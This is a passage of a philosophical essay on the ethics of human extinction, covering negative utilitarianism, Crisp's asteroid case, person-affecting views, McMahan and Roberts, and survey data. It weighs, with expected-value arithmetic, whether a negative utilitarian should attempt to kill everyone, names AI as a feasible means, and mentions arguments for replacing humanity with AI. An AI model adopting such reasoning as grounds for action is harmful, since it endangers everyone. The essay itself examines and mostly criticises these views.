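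In *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, Da Silva (2015) argues that extinction is not necessarily bad on most plausible versions of consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by their results, because large enough gains to the present generation could make up for the loss of everyone who would have come later. Leslie's list may therefore be too short. If Reilly was right that Leslie's own ethics was utilitarian, Leslie himself might have had to accept humanity's replacement by happier beings, provided he was sure they were conscious.

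The danger each theory poses also depends on how easily the conditions for acting on it could arise. A classical utilitarian who expects a happy future would need both a way to kill everyone and a better population to replace humanity, while an absolute negative utilitarian would need only a way to kill everyone. Knutsson thinks the two situations are about equally likely to arise. He notes that artificial intelligence is among the most feasible ways to kill everyone, and that it might well produce enormous numbers of new sentient beings. A classical utilitarian could welcome that outcome, but it could horrify a negative utilitarian. If he is right, fear of what artificial intelligence might create gives negative utilitarians a reason to avoid one of the methods most likely to work.

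### Whether a negative utilitarian should try

Smart stipulated that the weapon was painless and certain to work. Knutsson lists several reasons why a real negative utilitarian would probably never be in the ruler's position.

The first attempt to kill everyone would probably fail. Knutsson doubts that even a nuclear war would do it, and thinks it would be extremely difficult with pathogens. A failed attempt would leave injured, bereaved and hungry survivors. Suppose that the future would otherwise contain 100 units of suffering, that success would reduce this to zero, and that failure would add 20. The attempt would then reduce expected suffering only if its chance of success were better than one in six. Most people who might try it therefore have a strong reason not to.

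But the calculation changes if the future is long. If it would contain 10,000 units of suffering and a failed attempt would still add 20, any chance of success above about one in 500 would be enough for the attempt to reduce expected suffering. A negative utilitarian who expects humans to spread through the galaxy, and suffering to spread with them, can't reject the attempt only because failure would add suffering.

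Destroying the world might not end suffering. If only humans died, the number of suffering wild animals might increase. If all sentient life died, it might evolve again. A later civilisation on Earth, or one from elsewhere, might spread more suffering through space than humans would have. Knutsson also raises the opposite possibility, that extinction would stop humans from multiplying suffering beyond Earth. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a negative utilitarian who tried to cause extinction would be risking billions of lives on a guess.

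Negative utilitarians also have reason to cooperate with people who disagree with them. They are a small minority and need other people's help with nearly everything they want to achieve, such as better pain relief or an end to factory farming. A group known to be planning a massacre would lose that help, and so would its more peaceful allies. However, like Smart's objection to tyranny, this argument assumes there will be a future. Nobody would be left to withdraw their cooperation after a successful attack, so the argument mainly counts against plans that might fail or be discovered.

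Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* includes uncertainty about which moral theory is true among the topics that bear on how to evaluate extinction risks. Suppose the ruler is 80 per cent sure of absolute negative utilitarianism and 20 per cent sure of classical utilitarianism. In the original example, using the weapon is 100 units better than sparing everyone on the absolute view and 900 units worse on the classical view. The expected result is 80 − 180 = −100, so the ruler should not use it. He would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of absolute negative utilitarianism for the sum to favour killing everyone.

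This assumes that a unit means the same thing in both theories, which philosophers dispute. It also handles threshold versions badly. If no amount of happiness can outweigh one case of torture, even a small credence in that view may dominate the sum. If another theory treats the murder of innocent people as equally impossible to outweigh, the method gives no answer. One could reasonably conclude that such questions shouldn't be settled by adding up scores.

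In another note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper discusses whether good ends justify bad means. He points out that the means are usually more certain than the end because they come sooner, and concludes that people have a duty to be sceptical of their own theories about cause and effect, especially when acting on them would do immediate evil. Destroying humanity is the extreme case, since the deaths are certain, the benefit depends on forecasts about the distant future, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

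A utilitarian could also train themselves never to consider killing everyone, on the grounds that people who keep firm rules usually do more good than people who calculate. Knutsson doesn't think this rescues either theory, because the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results. He adds that in that case it would probably be best for someone, such as a president or a dictator, to be prepared to do it. Presidents and dictators are also the people most likely to have the weapons, which weakens the hope that good habits would make the theory safe.

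### Crisp and the asteroid

A rule against killing would stop Smart's ruler, but it doesn't settle whether anyone must prevent an extinction they didn't cause. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, in *Would Extinction be so Bad?* (2021), imagines a huge asteroid that will end all life on Earth unless the reader deflects it. He thinks it isn't obvious that the reader should. He compares the pains and pleasures at stake using a test from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who suggested judging an outcome by imagining living through all of it. If God offered Crisp the chance to live through every experience that would occur if the asteroid missed, he would not eagerly accept.

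His main argument rests on a threshold view. He considers an hour of torture by electric shock, with its pain, terror and humiliation, and finds it "not unreasonable" to think no amount of pleasure, achievement, friendship or beauty could counterbalance it. Such torture will certainly occur if humanity survives, so on this view it would be better overall if the asteroid hit.

In a longer paper, *Pessimism about the Future*, Crisp answers two objections. One is that if an hour with a sore hangnail can be outweighed and an hour of torture can't, and a series of tiny steps connects them, then at some point a slightly higher voltage must make an infinite difference. Crisp compares this threshold to the one for baldness. People can know that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing how many hairs mark the boundary. The comparison explains how someone could be confident about the clear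 cases, but a boundary with such enormous consequences is still odd, wherever it lies.

The other objection divides the hour of torture into 3,600 separate seconds, spread over an immensely long and happy life. Most people would accept that life rather than die immediately, which suggests that the torture can be outweighed. Crisp replies that people underrate the seconds because they imagine them one at a time. His better reply is that torture involves dread and despair, which build up over minutes and can hardly arise in a single second. If that is right, the scattered seconds don't add up to the same experience as an hour of continuous torture, and the objection fails.

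Crisp also points out that most people who judge these cases have never been tortured. Victims often say they can't convey what it was like, and the writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered from a uterine tumour, reported that she couldn't recall her pain once it had passed. People may therefore underestimate agony, but they may also underestimate joys they have never had. Crisp finds the reverse view, that some experience is so good that it outweighs any amount of suffering, less plausible than his own, but he concedes that it may be no less reasonable.

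He suspects that people who would deflect the asteroid are biased towards the status quo. He asks them to imagine preventing a new world that would contain billions of excruciating lives and billions of excellent ones. Many would hesitate to let it begin. But nobody dies if a new world never begins, whereas the asteroid would kill billions of people who want to go on living. A person can treat the two cases differently for that reason without being biased.

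When critics call the conclusion absurd, Crisp replies that a principle is not false merely because its implications are counterintuitive. The Mises Institute's *Anti-life Ethics* calls his article one of the strangest arguments its author has ever read, but calling an argument strange does not refute it. However, Crisp's own premise is an intuition about a particular case, the hour of torture. If readers may trust their horror at the torture, they may also trust their horror at letting everyone die, so he needs a further reason to favor one over the other.

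Crisp suggests that a pessimist concerned with the whole universe might have to develop probes that seek out and destroy suffering life on other planets. He also sees our survival as some evidence against the view, because if advanced civilisations tended to discover that it was true, one of them might have destroyed us already. He says throughout that he is not claiming that extinction would be good, only that the possibility deserves much more attention.

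Even so, Crisp's case could tempt people whom Smart's would not. Letting an asteroid hit takes no weapon and no violence, and a government could present it as a decision about spending. But Crisp stipulates that only one person can deflect the asteroid. In practice, any country with a suitable rocket could try, so all of them would have to decide not to.

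## The view that merely possible people do not matter

Pessimists and strict negative utilitarians think an empty world would be better than ours. Other philosophers think only that it would be no worse, because people who never exist are not deprived of anything. Leslie also counted this view as a threat. It gives nobody a reason to kill, but it removes what Parfit thought was the most important reason to prevent extinction.

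Philosophers who disagree about whether merely possible people matter usually disagree about how to compare outcomes. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so adding happy lives improves it. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Merely possible people then have no claim to be brought into existence, however happy they would be.

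### Narveson on having happy children

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, the philosopher Jan Narveson (1967) defended utilitarianism against the common objection that it obliges people to have as many children as possible, provided the children would be more happy than miserable. He argued that "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, which implies nothing about how many people there should be.

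He added that a utilitarian's duties depend only on how actions affect other people, so it must always be possible to say whose happiness is at stake. Suppose a couple could have a happy child without making anyone else better or worse off. Being born would not make the child happier, because "happier" compares two states and the child had no earlier state. Since nobody's happiness would increase, on this view the couple have no moral reason to have the child.

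Average happiness can rise without anyone becoming happier. If 99 villagers each have a happiness of 1 and a baby is born with a happiness of 2, the average rises to 1.01, but the villagers are no happier than before. Narveson compared this to a king who promises his subjects that their general happiness will soon increase, then annexes a city of very happy Martians, leaving his subjects feeling cheated.

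Narveson accepted that a couple could have a good reason to have a child who would bring peace to the world, but the reason would be everyone else's happiness, not the child's. He thought people might have a duty to have children only if the population would suffer without growing, which he considered exceedingly rare. This might be the case if everyone stopped having children, because of the hardship for the last generation.

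J. J. C. Smart had imagined one universe with a million happy beings and another with two million, all equally happy, and said he could not help preferring the second. Narveson thought this was a matter of taste. He argued that we have a duty to keep our promises, but no duty to make as many as possible so that we can keep them. Similarly, we have duties to people who exist, but no duty to create people to whom we would then have duties. He concluded that a universe containing people would not, as such, be morally better than one without them.

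The comparison with promises is helpful only if happiness matters in the way that keeping promises does. Keeping a promise matters because someone is relying on it, and nobody relies on a promise that was never made. Smart would say that happiness is good in itself, so more of it is better wherever it occurs. Narveson rules this out from the start by requiring every improvement to be an improvement for somebody. His argument shows that utilitarians can consistently reject Smart's preference, but not that they must.

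Narveson (1983), in *On the survival of mankind*, applied similar reasoning to the whole species. Contract theories of ethics derive duties from an agreement among people, and those who don't exist can't take part in one. On libertarian theories, they also can't have rights that limit what living people may do. Narveson concluded that neither kind of theory yields a duty to keep the species going, and that utilitarians would disagree about such a duty depending on whether they accepted the total view. He regarded survival as a shared interest, which people would sustain through their wish for a future and their choices to have children.

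Narveson also concluded that no government could justify compulsory breeding or eugenics by appealing to the survival of the species. Leslie's list leaves out this advantage of the view. A ruler who believed that survival outweighed everything else could do terrible things to living people. But an interest in survival protects humanity only as long as people share it, and Narveson's view gives him no grounds to object if a generation freely stops caring.

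### Leslie's answer

Narveson's contract argument is open to Leslie's complaint about ethics that only settles conflicts among people. In *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?*, Leslie replied to people who say that a lifeless Earth could not be sad because nobody would be there to be sad about it. He thought it would still be sad. The people he was answering seem to confuse two meanings of "sad". Nobody would feel sad, but the situation might still be a pity. If a tyrant drugged a whole population into contentment, nobody in the country would be sad about it, but most outsiders would still call it a sad state of affairs.

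That example doesn't settle the question, because the drugged people exist and the tyrant has wronged them. An opponent can restate the objection more carefully by saying that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, whether or not they notice. Leslie has to reject that principle outright. His Platonic theory of why the cosmos exists made this easier for him than for most people.

In his notes to the article, Leslie also makes his objection to Rawls against average utilitarianism. That theory ranks outcomes by average happiness, so it gives no reason to double the population if happiness would be distributed as before. Leslie calls this a fatal defect, but many readers will think it a strength, since few people believe that a country with twice as many equally happy citizens has twice as much to be proud of.

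Franco Palazzi criticized Leslie's position at length. His *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* (2014) considers an extinction caused by people no longer having children, and argues that moral philosophers have not yet convincingly explained why it would be wrong.

Palazzi's targets include a story in Leslie's 1996 book. Leslie remarked that many philosophers think some large number of happy people would be enough, and in the story he put the number at 77 billion. He had earlier written about people in "windowless huts", whom nobody outside could conceivably help. His point was presumably that if 77 billion happy people already lived in such isolation somewhere, this view would imply that our disappearance was no loss, which he expected readers to find absurd. Palazzi objects that parts of the story are impossible in a deep sense, meaning that the laws of nature would have to change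 for them to happen.

This isn't a strong objection. Leslie suggested that the isolated people might live in other galaxies, which would not break any law of nature. An imaginary case can also test a principle without being realistic, as R. N. Smart's painless weapon does. But Leslie's story is a problem only for those who think that some number of people is enough. Narveson thinks extra happy people don't improve the world, no matter how many there are, so the existence of distant strangers doesn't affect his view.

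Palazzi has a better objection to Leslie's alternative theory. Leslie called himself a total utilitarian and also defended a kind of Neo-Platonism. Palazzi replies that Plato thought virtue good in itself, while a total utilitarian may have to break promises, betray friends or even kill someone he loves for a slight increase in total happiness. Leslie could stop calling himself a total utilitarian and still claim that a populated world is good, but he would then need another way to decide how much good it contains and how much people should sacrifice to preserve it.

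Palazzi also rejects the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare's attempt to derive duties to possible people from the Golden Rule. Hare argued that if we are glad nobody ended the pregnancy that led to our birth, we should not, other things being equal, end one that would lead to a life like ours. Palazzi imagines a married man whose wife doesn't want children and whose single neighbour does. Hare's method would seem to give the man a duty to have a secret child with the neighbour, because the happiness of the child, the neighbour and the man would outweigh the wife's wishes. Hare could reply that deceiving the wife weighs more than Palazzi allows, but Hare's method does count the possible child's interests, which Narveson wanted to avoid.

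### How much depends on it

Suppose that a programme would reduce the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, it saves 80 million lives in expectation. If we assume that 10 trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived, and count their lives equally, it also saves 100 billion future lives, 1,250 times as many. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers 10¹⁶ future lives a conservative estimate. On his figure, the same programme would save 100 trillion future lives in expectation.

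This difference may matter less in practice than it seems. If the programme cost a trillion dollars, it would save lives at $12,500 each on the narrow count and $10 each on the wide one. Both figures are far below the millions of dollars that rich countries routinely pay to prevent one road death. A government that ignored a danger of this size could not justify this by saying that possible people don't matter, because it would be neglecting its living citizens.

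The choice of view is decisive when a reduction in extinction risk is small or expensive. Suppose a programme spends a billion dollars to reduce the risk by one in a billion. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it saves 8 lives in expectation, at $125 million each, which few governments would pay. If 10 trillion future lives also count, it saves another 10,000, at about $100,000 each, and a government would have a strong reason to pay.

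Dangers in the distant future are harder to assess. A catastrophe in 200 years would kill nobody alive today, but a person-affecting view can still count the deaths of the many victims who would be born whether or not anyone acted against it now. A large enough policy, however, changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. On the strictest reading, hardly anyone born two centuries after such a policy will exist "anyway", and very little reason to protect them remains. Most defenders of person-affecting views try to avoid this result, which depends on exactly how the view is worded.

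If humanity dies out because everyone freely decides not to have children, there are no deaths to prevent on the narrow count, which excludes merely possible people. On the total view, which includes them, the decision could mean the loss of 10 trillion lives.

### Happy and miserable children

Narveson thought that the interests of people who don't exist yet sometimes matter. He believed that parents who know their child would be miserable, perhaps because of a painful hereditary disease, have a duty not to have the child. This looks inconsistent with his argument about happy children, because by the same reasoning a miserable child is no worse off than before its birth.

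He answers that people can break a duty only if they break it towards someone. If a couple have a child who suffers, there is a person whose suffering they could have prevented, so they have broken the duty to prevent suffering. If they decide not to have a happy child, there is nobody they have failed to make happy. McMahan (1981) called this pair of claims "the Asymmetry", and philosophers now usually call it the procreation asymmetry. Benatar's case for antinatalism uses a different asymmetry, between pain and pleasure.

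Many people find both claims obvious when they think about their own families. But Narveson's explanation makes it much safer morally to have no children, because only parents risk breaking a duty to their children. He noticed that nearly all parents would violate a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, since hardly any child will be as happy as possible, and he took this as a strong argument against such a duty.

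Palazzi's discussion of harm suggests a different way of judging happy and miserable births. If a bystander who can't prevent a murder kills the victim an instant before the murderer would have, the victim is no worse off overall, but the bystander has still harmed him. If someone can be harmed without being made worse off, parents can harm a child by giving it a life of constant pain. By the same reasoning, though, they could benefit a child by giving it a good life, and Narveson's argument that nobody gains from a happy birth would fail. Palazzi accepts that coming into existence can be good in this way, but he thinks there are good reasons to believe that harms which leave someone worse off matter more, and he doesn't conclude that people must have children.

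Another difficulty, raised by the Oxford philosopher John Broome, concerns the claim that adding a happy person is neutral, making the world neither better nor worse. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a happiness of 5, or the same child with a happiness of 8. If neutral means that adding a child leaves the world exactly as good, then the worlds with the child at 5 and at 8 are both as good as the world with no child. The two worlds with a child must then be equally good, which is absurd, since the child is happier in one and nobody is less happy.

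A defender can say that "neutral" means only that neither world is better, not that they are exactly equal. Broome's "greediness objection", which Frick (2017) discusses in *On the survival of humanity*, is directed at this reply. It can be adapted to extinction with one person who is alive now and one who may exist later:

| Outcome | Happiness of the living person | Happiness of the later person |
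|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 9 | none |
| Survival A | 9 | 8 |
| Survival B | 10 | 5 |

Survival A differs from extinction only by adding a happy person, so on this view it is not better. But Survival A is better than Survival B, if a gain of 3 for one person outweighs a loss of 1 for the other. So Survival B can't be better than extinction, because then Survival A would be too. Yet the living person is happier in Survival B than in extinction. The only other difference is the extra person, whose addition is supposed to be neutral but cancels this gain. On this version, a philosopher who thought extra people were neutral might be unable to call extinction worse even when it also harmed the living.

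Philosophers can avoid this problem by rejecting the trade between the two people, or by making neutrality depend on which options are available. Either way, the simple claim that extra happy people make no difference needs substantial revision before anyone can use it to judge human extinction.

### Objections to extinction that don't count possible people

The accounts below differ mainly about what is wrong with extinction besides the killing, and about whether a voluntary end would be bad.

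In *On becoming extinct*, James Lenman (2002) argues that it does not matter, from an impersonal point of view, when humanity disappears. This conflicts with the total view, on which another million years of good lives would be an enormous gain. Lenman thinks people's reasons to care about survival come from their own lives. They want successors who will remember them and carry on their work, and many want children to whom they can leave something they value. He considers this wish reasonable and even virtuous, but thinks other reasons can outweigh it. In his view, people should not insist on having descendants if they know that many of those descendants will suffer greatly.

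Lenman can therefore object to an extinction next year on behalf of everyone who hopes for successors. People in the year 3000 would presumably have similar hopes and could make the same objection. It would not apply to a generation that no longer cared what came after it. His account explains why almost everyone alive has a reason to prevent extinction, but makes that reason depend on attachments that could change.

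Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a contractualist account based on the work of T. M. Scanlon. Roughly, an act is wrong if it can't be justified to each person affected, using principles that no one could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object, and only on their own behalf. She assumes that merely possible people can't be harmed by not existing, so the number of lives that never begin doesn't help to make extinction wrong. On this account, extinction is wrong because of its effects on people who exist, such as pain, early death, and the distress of knowing that everything they care about is ending.

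These are serious objections, and they forbid R. N. Smart's ruler to use his weapon even if it is painless, because his victims would lose the rest of their lives. But if everyone freely agreed to have no children and accepted the hardship of being the last, nobody would have a complaint. Critics reply that Scanlon's test does not itself exclude possible people, who might reasonably reject a rule letting humanity die out. However, a theory that allowed possible people to object to extinction would have to explain why they couldn't also object whenever a couple decided against another child.

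The philosopher Johann Frick contrasts two reasons to ensure the survival of humanity. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to this value. Mogensen groups Frick with philosophers who emphasise conserving valuable things that already exist.

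Someone who values the tiger as a species wants there to be tigers in the future, but need not want as many as the forests can hold. Frick can likewise say that humanity ought to continue without saying that any couple ought to have another child. His account also implies that a voluntary, painless extinction would be wrong, which Finneron-Burns's does not. People who reject the total view can therefore still get most of what Leslie wanted.

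Frick's view doesn't settle how much the value of humanity weighs against people's lives. Suppose that humanity could survive a disaster only as 10,000 people in bunkers, whose descendants would all have lives slightly worse than nothing. If the value of humanity outweighs their misery, Frick would have to recommend creating people who would be better off never having existed. If it doesn't, he needs to say how much misery would outweigh it. The total view has an answer because it measures everything in well-being, but it has the unwelcome implication that happier beings could replace humans without loss. Defenders of replacing humanity with AI have used this implication in their arguments.

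Palazzi offers his own explanation of why a premature end to humanity might be wrong. He treats having and raising a child as an act that can go beyond duty, provided the parents act for the child's sake. He also thinks people owe gratitude and fairness to their ancestors, who gave them their existence and much else, and that a generation that let humanity end too early might fail in this. He adds that nobody can ask people to risk, for the sake of possible future people, what makes their own lives worth living.

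An advantage of Palazzi's approach is that the people we owe something to actually existed. But many of our ancestors had children without choosing to, and Palazzi admits that his requirement of an unselfish intention is demanding. Gratitude for a gift also doesn't usually oblige someone to give the same gift to a stranger. Gratitude might require people not to waste what earlier generations built, which is some reason to want heirs, but a weaker one than Frick's.

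### McMahan and Roberts

Jeff McMahan believes that none of these substitutes is enough. He presented his argument in a lecture, *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation* (University of Illinois, 2025), and Melinda Roberts answered it that June at a conference in Oxford. Her *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025) describes his position as the belief that extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes.

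McMahan starts from Jonathan Glover's case in which everyone alive could take a pill that would make their lives as good as possible but leave them infertile, so they would be the last generation. In Roberts's numbers, the pill raises each living person's well-being from 8 to 10, but prevents the existence of very many future people who would each have had 10. If taking the pill would be worse, the reason can't be its effect on the living, who all gain. McMahan concludes that the reason must be the people who would have had good lives, and who matter for their own sakes.

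Roberts agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter morally, even if they never exist, and that a happy life benefits the person who has it. She thinks his argument also needs the claim that every loss counts against the outcome in which it occurs, even if the person who suffers it never exists in that outcome. She rejects this claim and proposes that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists there. On this rule, a miserable child's suffering counts against having the child, but the happiness a child misses by never existing does not count against childlessness.

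This is a better defence of the procreation asymmetry than Narveson's, because Roberts does not have to deny that people can benefit from being born. McMahan can still ask why losses should work this way. He argues that if the miserable child's interests give us a reason not to create it, the happy child's interests should give us a reason to create it. Roberts rightly replies that assuming this begs the question, but her rule is also an assumption, supported mainly by the intuitions it explains.

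McMahan's other argument is harder to answer. He imagines that we could populate a distant planet with a great many people. Most would have good lives, but it is statistically certain that a smaller number would have lives worse than nothing. If the misery counts against the project and the happiness does not count in its favour, going ahead would be wrong. McMahan finds this unacceptable and thinks we would be required to populate the planet.

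The same reasoning applies to Earth. If one in a thousand of 10 trillion future people had a life worse than nothing, there would be 10 billion miserable lives. A strict defender of the asymmetry, who gives no weight to the happy lives, would have to regard humanity's continuation as very bad, apart from its effects on people already alive. They would then agree with negative utilitarians that extinction would be good, even if they had started out believing only that it would be no loss.

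Roberts tries to avoid this by considering each possible person separately. Each would have a very good chance of a good life and a small chance of a miserable one. She compares this to a parent whose child will have a life with zero wellbeing unless the parent takes a risk that would very probably improve it greatly but might leave it far below zero. Taking the risk seems permissible even if it turns out badly, and she argues that the same is true of populating the planet.

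The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the parent's child will exist in any case and could gain from the risk, while the unpopulated planet has no one who could gain. Roberts also accepts that the outcome in which the planet has some miserable inhabitants is worse than the outcome in which it has none at all, though her view permits people to choose the worse outcome. Applied to human survival, her view would have done little to reassure Leslie. It permits us to keep humanity going, but implies that, other things being equal, an empty future would be better than one with even a few miserable lives in it.

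McMahan's view has difficulties too, which he presents as a dilemma. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe. If it is strong, it explains why extinction would be so bad, but people will have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept.

A weak reason to create each happy person might add up to a strong reason to avoid extinction without obliging couples to have children. Suppose the reason to create one happy person is only a thousandth as strong as the reason to save a life. For a couple, the cost of raising a child could easily outweigh it. But 10 trillion future people would together still count as much as 10 billion lives saved, which is more than everyone now alive.

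Roberts objects to this kind of adding up. She thinks a parent could not make up for mistreating one child by having twenty more happy ones, or any other number. Many people will agree, but it is less clear that they should say the same about a government choosing between a policy that helps its present citizens slightly and one that allows humanity to have a future. The citizens who get slightly less help are not in the position of a mistreated child. Roberts also fears that counting the future in this way would eventually justify drastic sacrifices by living people for a tiny chance that humanity will survive forever. Anyone who gives possible people some weight needs a limit on such sacrifices.

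### What people say about Parfit's comparison

Parfit thought the last 1 per cent of deaths would make the greater difference, but he expected most people to disagree. To test this, Schubert and colleagues asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They avoided Parfit's words "peace" and "nuclear war", and used 80 per cent instead of his 99 per cent so that recovery would be more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater, and the researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

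They ran the question on 1,251 people in Britain, then repeated it with 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. A further 71 participants were people who named reducing risks to humanity's future as their most important cause. Some groups saw a changed version of the question:

- The catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans.
- It made people sterile instead of killing them.
- A note reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences.
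- Survivors went on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

The table gives the percentage of those who answered the second question and found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Committed to reducing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
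| Excellent future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. The reminder roughly doubled the percentage in both countries, which supports this. The sterility question comes closest to the dispute between Narveson and Leslie, because nobody dies. Even there, most people did not find the complete end of humanity uniquely bad, and the American result did not differ significantly from the one for the original question. But sterility also harms the living, so someone might choose the first difference because 80 per cent of people had lost the chance to have children.

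These answers don't show that most people think possible people are worthless. At today's population, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent would cause 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction would cause another 1.6 billion. To choose the second difference as the greater, a participant has to think that the loss of the future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone could give future generations real weight without believing that. The excellent-future version also both reminds participants of the future and tells them it will be wonderful. Comparing it with the version that only reminds them shows that the expected quality of future lives matters to people, as it does on the total view.

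In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint of 4. People who thought it does were more likely to consider extinction bad, but the correlation was only 0.22. Many people evidently consider extinction bad for other reasons.

In the same survey, 78 per cent called human extinction bad when the only other answer was "not bad". *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked a similar question but did not repeat the comparison of catastrophes. Between 66 and 70 per cent of its American and Chinese participants called extinction within the next hundred years bad. A further 21 to 27 per cent chose "neither good nor bad", an answer the earlier survey did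 not offer, so the lower figure need not mean that opinions have changed. The most strongly endorsed reasons for calling extinction bad included the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. Finneron-Burns could accept the last of these reasons, and the loss of progress is closer to Frick's concern for humanity than to a concern for the number of happy lives.

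## Relativism and the denial of objective value

Leslie and Schopenhauer disagree about whether the world is better than nothing, but both assume that one of them is mistaken. Several theories in moral philosophy deny this. They are neutral on whether humanity should survive, but they imply that the answer depends on people's customs, feelings or choices. Objectivists, such as Leslie, think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them.

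### Relativism, emotivism and prescriptivism

Relativists accept that there are moral truths to be known, as Ahumibe notes in *Moral objectivity and religion* (1980), but hold that each is true only relative to a culture, person or standard. "It is wrong to let humanity die out" could then be true in one society and false in another, much as driving on the left is legal in Britain and illegal in France.

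Emotivists think that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Someone who calls extinction terrible is expressing horror. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer published a provocative version of this theory in 1936. According to one of the Gifford Lectures, a Scottish series on religion and philosophy, his critics said that it made morality a matter of taste and implied that nothing was really better or worse than anything else. Another lecture in the series describes a further complaint, that emotivism leaves no room for moral argument. If two people disagree about extinction but neither has asserted anything, no evidence can count against either of them, and each can only try to change how the other feels.

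Prescriptivists think that a moral statement tells people what to do, and that the speaker must be willing to apply it to everyone in similar circumstances. R. M. Hare, who developed the theory, wanted to make room for rational argument about morality again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* recounts a dream in which he stood on a mountain top, pleased to have found a way of answering moral questions rationally. Then the mist cleared, and he saw the graves of all the philosophers who had thought the same.

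Under Hare's test, R. N. Smart's ruler, who wants to destroy humanity painlessly, can't call this right unless he would also accept being killed if he were one of the victims who want to live. Many people who want to destroy humanity would fail this test, but someone who sincerely accepted his own death for the sake of ending suffering would pass. An emotivist or relativist could say only that such a person has different attitudes or standards.

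Hare, a leading opponent of objective value, used the same method to argue for duties to possible people. He therefore gave people more reason to continue the species than Narveson's utilitarianism did.

### Why Leslie objected

Leslie's worry about such theories seems to run like this:

1. Protecting humanity over the coming centuries will take costly efforts that mostly benefit people who aren't born yet.
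2. People will make these efforts only if they think that human survival is really worth them.
3. If nothing has value apart from people's attitudes or customs, then nothing is really worth struggling for.
4. People who come to believe this will therefore do less to prevent extinction.

The third step is a logical claim, and whether it holds depends on what "really" means. If it means "independently of what anyone thinks", the step is true but trivial, since it only restates the theory. If it means "truly", a relativist can reject the step. A twenty-pound note has value only because people are willing to accept it, yet nobody concludes that it isn't truly worth twenty pounds. The fourth step predicts how people will react, and it could be right even if the third is wrong, because people often draw conclusions that don't follow. The example of money also illustrates what might worry Leslie,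 since a currency becomes worthless once people stop trusting it.

Leslie attacked prescriptivism by name long before his book on extinction. *Efforts to Explain all Existence* (Leslie 1978) argues that if ethical claims only prescribe how people or gods should act, none could hold where there were no people or gods. It would then be meaningless to say that, if nobody existed, it would be good for a universe with people to come into existence. Leslie makes the same complaint about theories that reduce ethics to duties. He asks readers to imagine that scientists had annihilated everything: "Would the resulting blankness be in no way unfortunate?"

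A prescriptivist can answer that the blankness would be very unfortunate. The scientists and everyone they killed existed before it, and any of them could have condemned the plan. Nobody has to be present in an empty world to judge it. Leslie makes a similar point in the same paper: nobody could correctly affirm that nothing exists, since the words would themselves be things, but there might still have been nothing. His objection is therefore weak as a defence of human survival, because any generation that could let humanity die out can also care whether it does.

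Relativism has more trouble with voluntary human extinction. Suppose in the year 2300 everyone belongs to a single culture that approves of dying out, and they all stop having children. If moral truth depends on the culture of the people acting, they do nothing wrong. If it depends on the culture of the person judging, someone today can condemn them by today's standards, but they can dismiss the criticism by their own. Leslie can say they are making a terrible mistake, whatever their culture approves of.

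*The Last Word by Thomas Nagel*, a review in Philosophy Now of the American philosopher's book, quotes his objection to relativising claims in this way. Nagel argues that if a statement isn't about the speaker, adding "This is what I would do" or "This is my form of life" contributes nothing to it. If he is right, a relativist who condemns extinction "by our standards" should either drop the qualification or admit to talking about us rather than extinction. Relativists would reply that the qualification explains why the statement is true. Either way, the relativist still opposes extinction. Relativism doesn't require people to tolerate those whose standards differ, and a relativist could fight Smart's ruler as hard as anyone else.

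### Leslie's theory of what ought to exist

Leslie wanted ethical claims to hold even in an empty universe because he used them to explain why things exist. In Closer To Truth's *An Interview with John Leslie*, he traces the idea to a popular guide to philosophy that he read before university. He presented it in the 1978 paper and defended it in *Value and existence* (1979), which has chapters on "Ethical Requiredness" and "Hostile Ethical Theories".

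Even if nothing existed, a good universe would still be possible, while a round square would not. Leslie claims that there would also be a need for a good universe. He calls this need an ethical requirement, and says it is satisfied when what is needed comes to exist, much as a causal requirement is satisfied when its effect occurs. He suggests that a strong enough ethical requirement might bring what is needed into existence by itself, with no creator or mechanism involved. He admits that the meaning of the words doesn't guarantee this, but he thinks nobody can rule it out by reflection alone.

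Puccetti (1993), in *Does the Universe exist because it ought to?*, objects that the universe could certainly be better, which is surprising if goodness produced it. Leslie anticipates this in his paper, saying that ethical requirements often conflict and that a world with life and freedom may be impossible without crimes and natural disasters. The weaker requirements then go unmet, and people have to make moral efforts.

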